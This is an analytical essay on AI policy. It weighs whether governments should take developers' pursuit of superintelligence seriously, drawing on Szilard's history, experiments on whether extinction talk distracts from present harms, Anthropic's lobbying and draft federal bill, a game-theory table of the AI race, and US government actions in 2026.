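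Another advantage of waiting is that people may learn more. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and once he had the equipment, he and Zinn needed only an afternoon to see the neutrons. When a test is that cheap and quick, it makes sense to run it before doing anything expensive. AI has no such test, but the growing length of tasks that models can finish and their scores on real freelance work provide some of the same information more slowly.

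The evidence can also arrive suddenly. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he had failed to make it work. Early in January he heard that uranium atoms could be split, and on 26 January he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal. He knew the idea as well as anyone, yet he gave up on it only weeks before learning that it might work. People who wait for experts to become confident before they start preparing could get just as little notice.

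Whether waiting is cautious also depends on who is waiting. Jones reviews a study in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if its harm is irreversible, because people can adopt the technology later but can't undo the harm. That reasoning favors developers who wait before releasing a dangerous system. It gives little support to governments that wait before regulating one, since they can usually repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary.

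Delay can also raise the yearly cost of precautions. In Jones's model, the United States should spend 10.2 percent of its income on safety each year if the danger is 20 years away, and 16.9 percent if it is five years away, because there is less time to spread the spending over. The percentages depend on his guesses about how effective the spending would be, but a government that starts late will generally have to do more at once.

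### What skeptics have to grant

Dan Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism" and starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Few claims are more extraordinary than the claim that AI will transform the world within a few years. But in his November 2026 essay, Williams concedes that he knows of no "knockdown" argument for skepticism. Skeptics must therefore allow that their opponents might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

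The lack of a decisive objection isn't enough reason to take a prospect seriously. Nobody has a decisive argument against an alien invasion next year, and as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, governments don't worry much about that. Williams's argument works because he also gives evidence that AI developers might succeed, and there is no comparable evidence for an alien invasion. Well-informed people take the prospect of success seriously, some of them have good forecasting records, and AI has recently done things that most forecasters thought very unlikely.

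He doesn't say how much weight the possibility deserves. A skeptic could accept everything he writes and still put p at 10 percent, as Fermi did. That is above the threshold for the precaution with b = 0 or b = 0.5, but far below the 50 percent that the weaker precaution requires, so the skeptic can reasonably refuse that one. The precaution with b = 3 isn't worth taking even for someone certain that the developers will succeed.

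## Whether taking the aim seriously does harm of its own

The threshold formula includes the downsides of a precaution, but some critics think the harm begins earlier, when governments and the public start to treat superintelligence as a serious prospect. They say this diverts attention from people AI is already hurting, lets the companies write their own rules, speeds up the race and makes the outcome look inevitable. If they are right, even a public hearing can do more harm than it appears to.

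### Distraction from present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though the House couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

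O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that debate over whether a future machine might eliminate humanity already distracts from how AI affects people today, such as the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. O'Sullivan's best evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked by President Trump. The order mentioned civil rights and labor but put its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models.

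*AGI Hype*, a forum post, explains why companies might want lawmakers to concentrate on AGI. If AGI never arrives, the companies can sell ordinary AI under loose rules on copyright, transparency and market power. If it does arrive, nobody can predict what will happen to their business under any rules. The companies therefore do best to favor policies aimed at AGI. But this argument holds only if those policies leave their current business alone, and a pause on training larger models would cost them money whether or not AGI ever arrived.

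Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human survival. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

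Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could be due to chance. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

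One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, the drop just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment is unlikely.

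Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that talk of distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

That caution is sensible, because little can be inferred from the experiments about legislators or newsrooms. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers highly, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for warehouse work. The experimenters chose the headlines themselves, so they didn't test how editors choose them, which is the critics' main complaint. A single sitting also can't show what months of such news would do.

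Until recently, extinction drew little public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized people least in every demographic group. Jobs and children worked best. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after famous warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger protection against catastrophe, and they recommend talking about present harms to get it. Their data predate the alarms of summer 2026, though, so extinction may now compete with present harms for attention.

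Evidence about legislators is thinner. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so senators were still considering present problems. Leach does think the hearings neglected current harms, but because witnesses and senators talked about curing cancer and stopping climate change, which made any damage along the way seem worth it. If Leach is right, the developers' optimism distracted senators more than their warnings did.

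### What the companies lobbied for

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, suspects that talk of all-powerful AI helps companies do this and leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Merchant points out that such talk has always had financial uses. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he needed money for the Dartmouth summer study. O'Sullivan adds that developers who present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians" are claiming a role that requires huge investment and minimal regulation.

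Some critics expect the companies to seek strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Others expect them to use their reputation for candor to get weak rules.

The lobbying record does not fit well with a joint plan for strict rules. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, Amodei described his part in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, in a December 2026 post. He wrote that all the big companies hated the bill far more than they hate most legislation. He thought the governor would veto it unless at least one of them was neutral. He drafted several alternative versions himself, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway.

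The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies have also since disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Amodei says Anthropic pushed for laws stronger than California's current one in five states, including Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing the country's strongest such law, in Illinois. A single company could still gain from such laws if it already does what they require, as Karpf argues about Anthropic. But companies that were using fear to shut out rivals would be unlikely to fight the rules so hard.

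There is better evidence that a company might use its reputation to get weak rules. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court.

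In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and the developers they evaluate could pay them. A court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, users and the public, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including one in Illinois, the state where Amodei is proudest of Anthropic's work.

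Hashim concedes that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on computer security, escaped models and automated AI research. But he thinks the draft might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law, and that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text only put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices, and promised to revise the part about state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a draft like this can become the starting point for negotiations. Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes but said he had never read the draft because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. That may be true, and it makes a deliberate scheme less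 likely. But it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection, since legislators who see a weak bill from the company best known for its warnings may conclude that a weak bill is enough.

Amodei's post drew nearly 1.9 million views and a lot of anger. According to 华尔街见闻, one user asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws, and others accused him of trying to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's. Safety advocates had attacked Anthropic for asking too little of developers. Both complaints could be fair, because Anthropic sought strong state laws and also circulated a federal draft that would have overridden some of them.

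### Warnings and the race

Warnings about AGI helped to create two of the companies now racing to build it. In a May 2015 email later made public in their lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and told investors they had started their company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

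DeepMind already existed and Google had bought it, so the warnings didn't start the race by themselves. But each founder who concluded that a more careful company should reach human-level AI first gave the existing companies another competitor to worry about.

Governments have taken up the same reasoning. Leach uses the term "AI nationalism" for the idea that American companies are protecting the country's values and interests. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the Senate subcommittee that it had to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, which he was renaming "super intelligence". His staff posted the message as "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

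Trump's slogan takes the prize seriously and leaves out the danger. That matters, because belief in the danger can change whether a country wants to race at all. Suppose two countries each choose to race or to go slowly. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each can expect half. A catastrophe wipes out the prize and costs each country L. Its probability is 10 percent if both race, 8 percent if one does and 2 percent if neither does. With these invented numbers, one country can expect the following:

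| This country | Its rival | Expected result if L = 100 | Expected result if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | Goes slowly | 47 | 29 |
| Races | Goes slowly | 84 | 12 |
| Goes slowly | Races | −8 | −80 |
| Races | Races | 35 | −55 |

If the harm from a catastrophe would be no greater than the benefit of winning the race to build advanced AI, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, each country does best by doing what the other does. In that case, a government that believes the warnings will go slowly, but only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

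Promises can't provide that trust, because even a country that secretly plans to race wants its rival to go slowly. Its expected payoff is then 12 instead of −55. The same problem applies to statements by Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who both said in 2026 that they would favor slowing down if others did too. Someone in their position would say this whether they meant it or hoped that only the others would slow down.

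The AI Futures Project therefore wants a slowdown that each side can check. According to Axios' *First look*, the group proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would share nearly everything except the models themselves, so outsiders could inspect their work. Neither government has agreed, and inspectors might miss a secret project. But the proposal shows that people can take the developers' aim seriously without concluding that their own side has to win.

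### The claim that nobody can stop it

O'Sullivan's most serious charge is that developers present a political choice as a prediction. If superintelligence is inevitable, the only question left is who should manage it, and its developers are the obvious candidates.

Leach found this idea throughout the Senate hearings. Altman described a choice between giving society time to adjust to new systems and building a very powerful one in secret before releasing it all at once. Leach notes that Altman left out the option of not building such a system. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", although he thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away. When a legislator predicts that there will be no pause, the prediction can make one less likely, because Congress is one of the few bodies that could order it.

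Leach argues that the senators took the idea from industry, but the evidence for that is weaker. One example is that Dally and Senator Cory Booker both said the AI genie was out of the bottle. Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have been repeating Dally. Leach's observation that the industry contradicts itself is more convincing. Its representatives called AI impossible to stop, but also so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might hold it back.

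O'Sullivan overstates the case by writing that the superintelligence story has "very little to do with any scientific consensus". Researchers don't agree about superintelligence, but more than a third of respondents in Grace's 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, however the question was worded.

People can take the stated aim seriously without calling it inevitable. The companies pursuing it need chips, electricity and permission to operate, and governments can restrict all three. Even if somebody will eventually build superintelligence, a law could still affect who builds it and when. The AI Futures Project, for example, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it by more than a decade.

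### What governments did with the statements

At the last Senate hearing, on 17 September 2024, the subcommittee heard from people who had left the companies or their boards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the leading companies were "treating building AGI as an entirely serious goal". Senator Josh Hawley said these witnesses had less of a vested interest than executives in painting a rosy picture, TIME reported. Blumenthal said that the latest predictions put AGI one to three years away, and that the lesson of social media was "don't trust Big Tech". The senators, like courts, gave more weight to witnesses with less to gain. But Congress passed no law requiring oversight of AGI.

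The executive branch has acted more forcefully than its public statements suggest. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework, explicitly not a license, under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

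Three months later Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). He soon softened this, setting up a task force on AI in October and saying in early November that "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

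The June action shows that a president's dismissal of the danger doesn't reliably predict what the government will do. But it doesn't clearly prove that officials believed the warnings, because a government can use safety as a pretext to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious" executive branch.

Bernie Sanders has used the developers' statements most directly. In March 2026 he proposed to halt construction of large data centers until Congress passed laws on AI. The findings in his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quote Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon" and Amodei predicting that it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. For Sanders, at least, concern about extinction hasn't drawn attention away from present harms, since the new laws would have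 to cover job losses, civil rights and electricity bills as well as "the future of humanity".

Bernie Sanders's September bill with Greg Casar went further. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could carry 20 years in prison. Sanders answered the objection about China by citing Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

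The bill's chances depended on a Congress that will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after their November wins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature and so could be much milder than a ban. Amodei has said he will lobby personally over the coming months, so the developers will still have a say in what the legislation contains.

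### Attention without trust

Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, point out that AI leaders may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone. Both claims can be true, though people who accept one often reject the other. Whether the scenario deserves attention depends on the evidence that developers might succeed and that success would be dangerous. Developers' incentives, their conduct and what happens to them if they are wrong determine whether they deserve trust or power.

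Whether or not a government believes the warnings about AGI, it can leave decisions about the technology to the developers or take those decisions away from them. Sanders believes many of the warnings and wants to take decisions away from the people who gave them. OpenAI's founders also took the danger seriously, but they saw it as a reason to build AGI themselves. Trump has dismissed the danger and opposes robust regulation, without which the developers would keep most of the decisions. So refusing to take AGI seriously doesn't necessarily reduce the companies' power, and may increase it.

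*AGI Hype* recommends weighing evidence from the whole field instead of planning around Altman's predictions. This seems right, though that evidence may still suggest that AGI is likely. A government that followed this advice could use developers' warnings as a reason to investigate, then pay its own evaluators and set its own tests.

A company would also have to decide for itself when a danger had become serious enough to act on. In an August letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sanders (2026) quoted their companies' promises to stop or delay development if safety measures fell behind. Meta had promised to stop if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and nobody could reduce the risk. Sanders told them, "That moment is here." But the passage he quoted doesn't specify who makes the assessment, so Meta could disagree with him.
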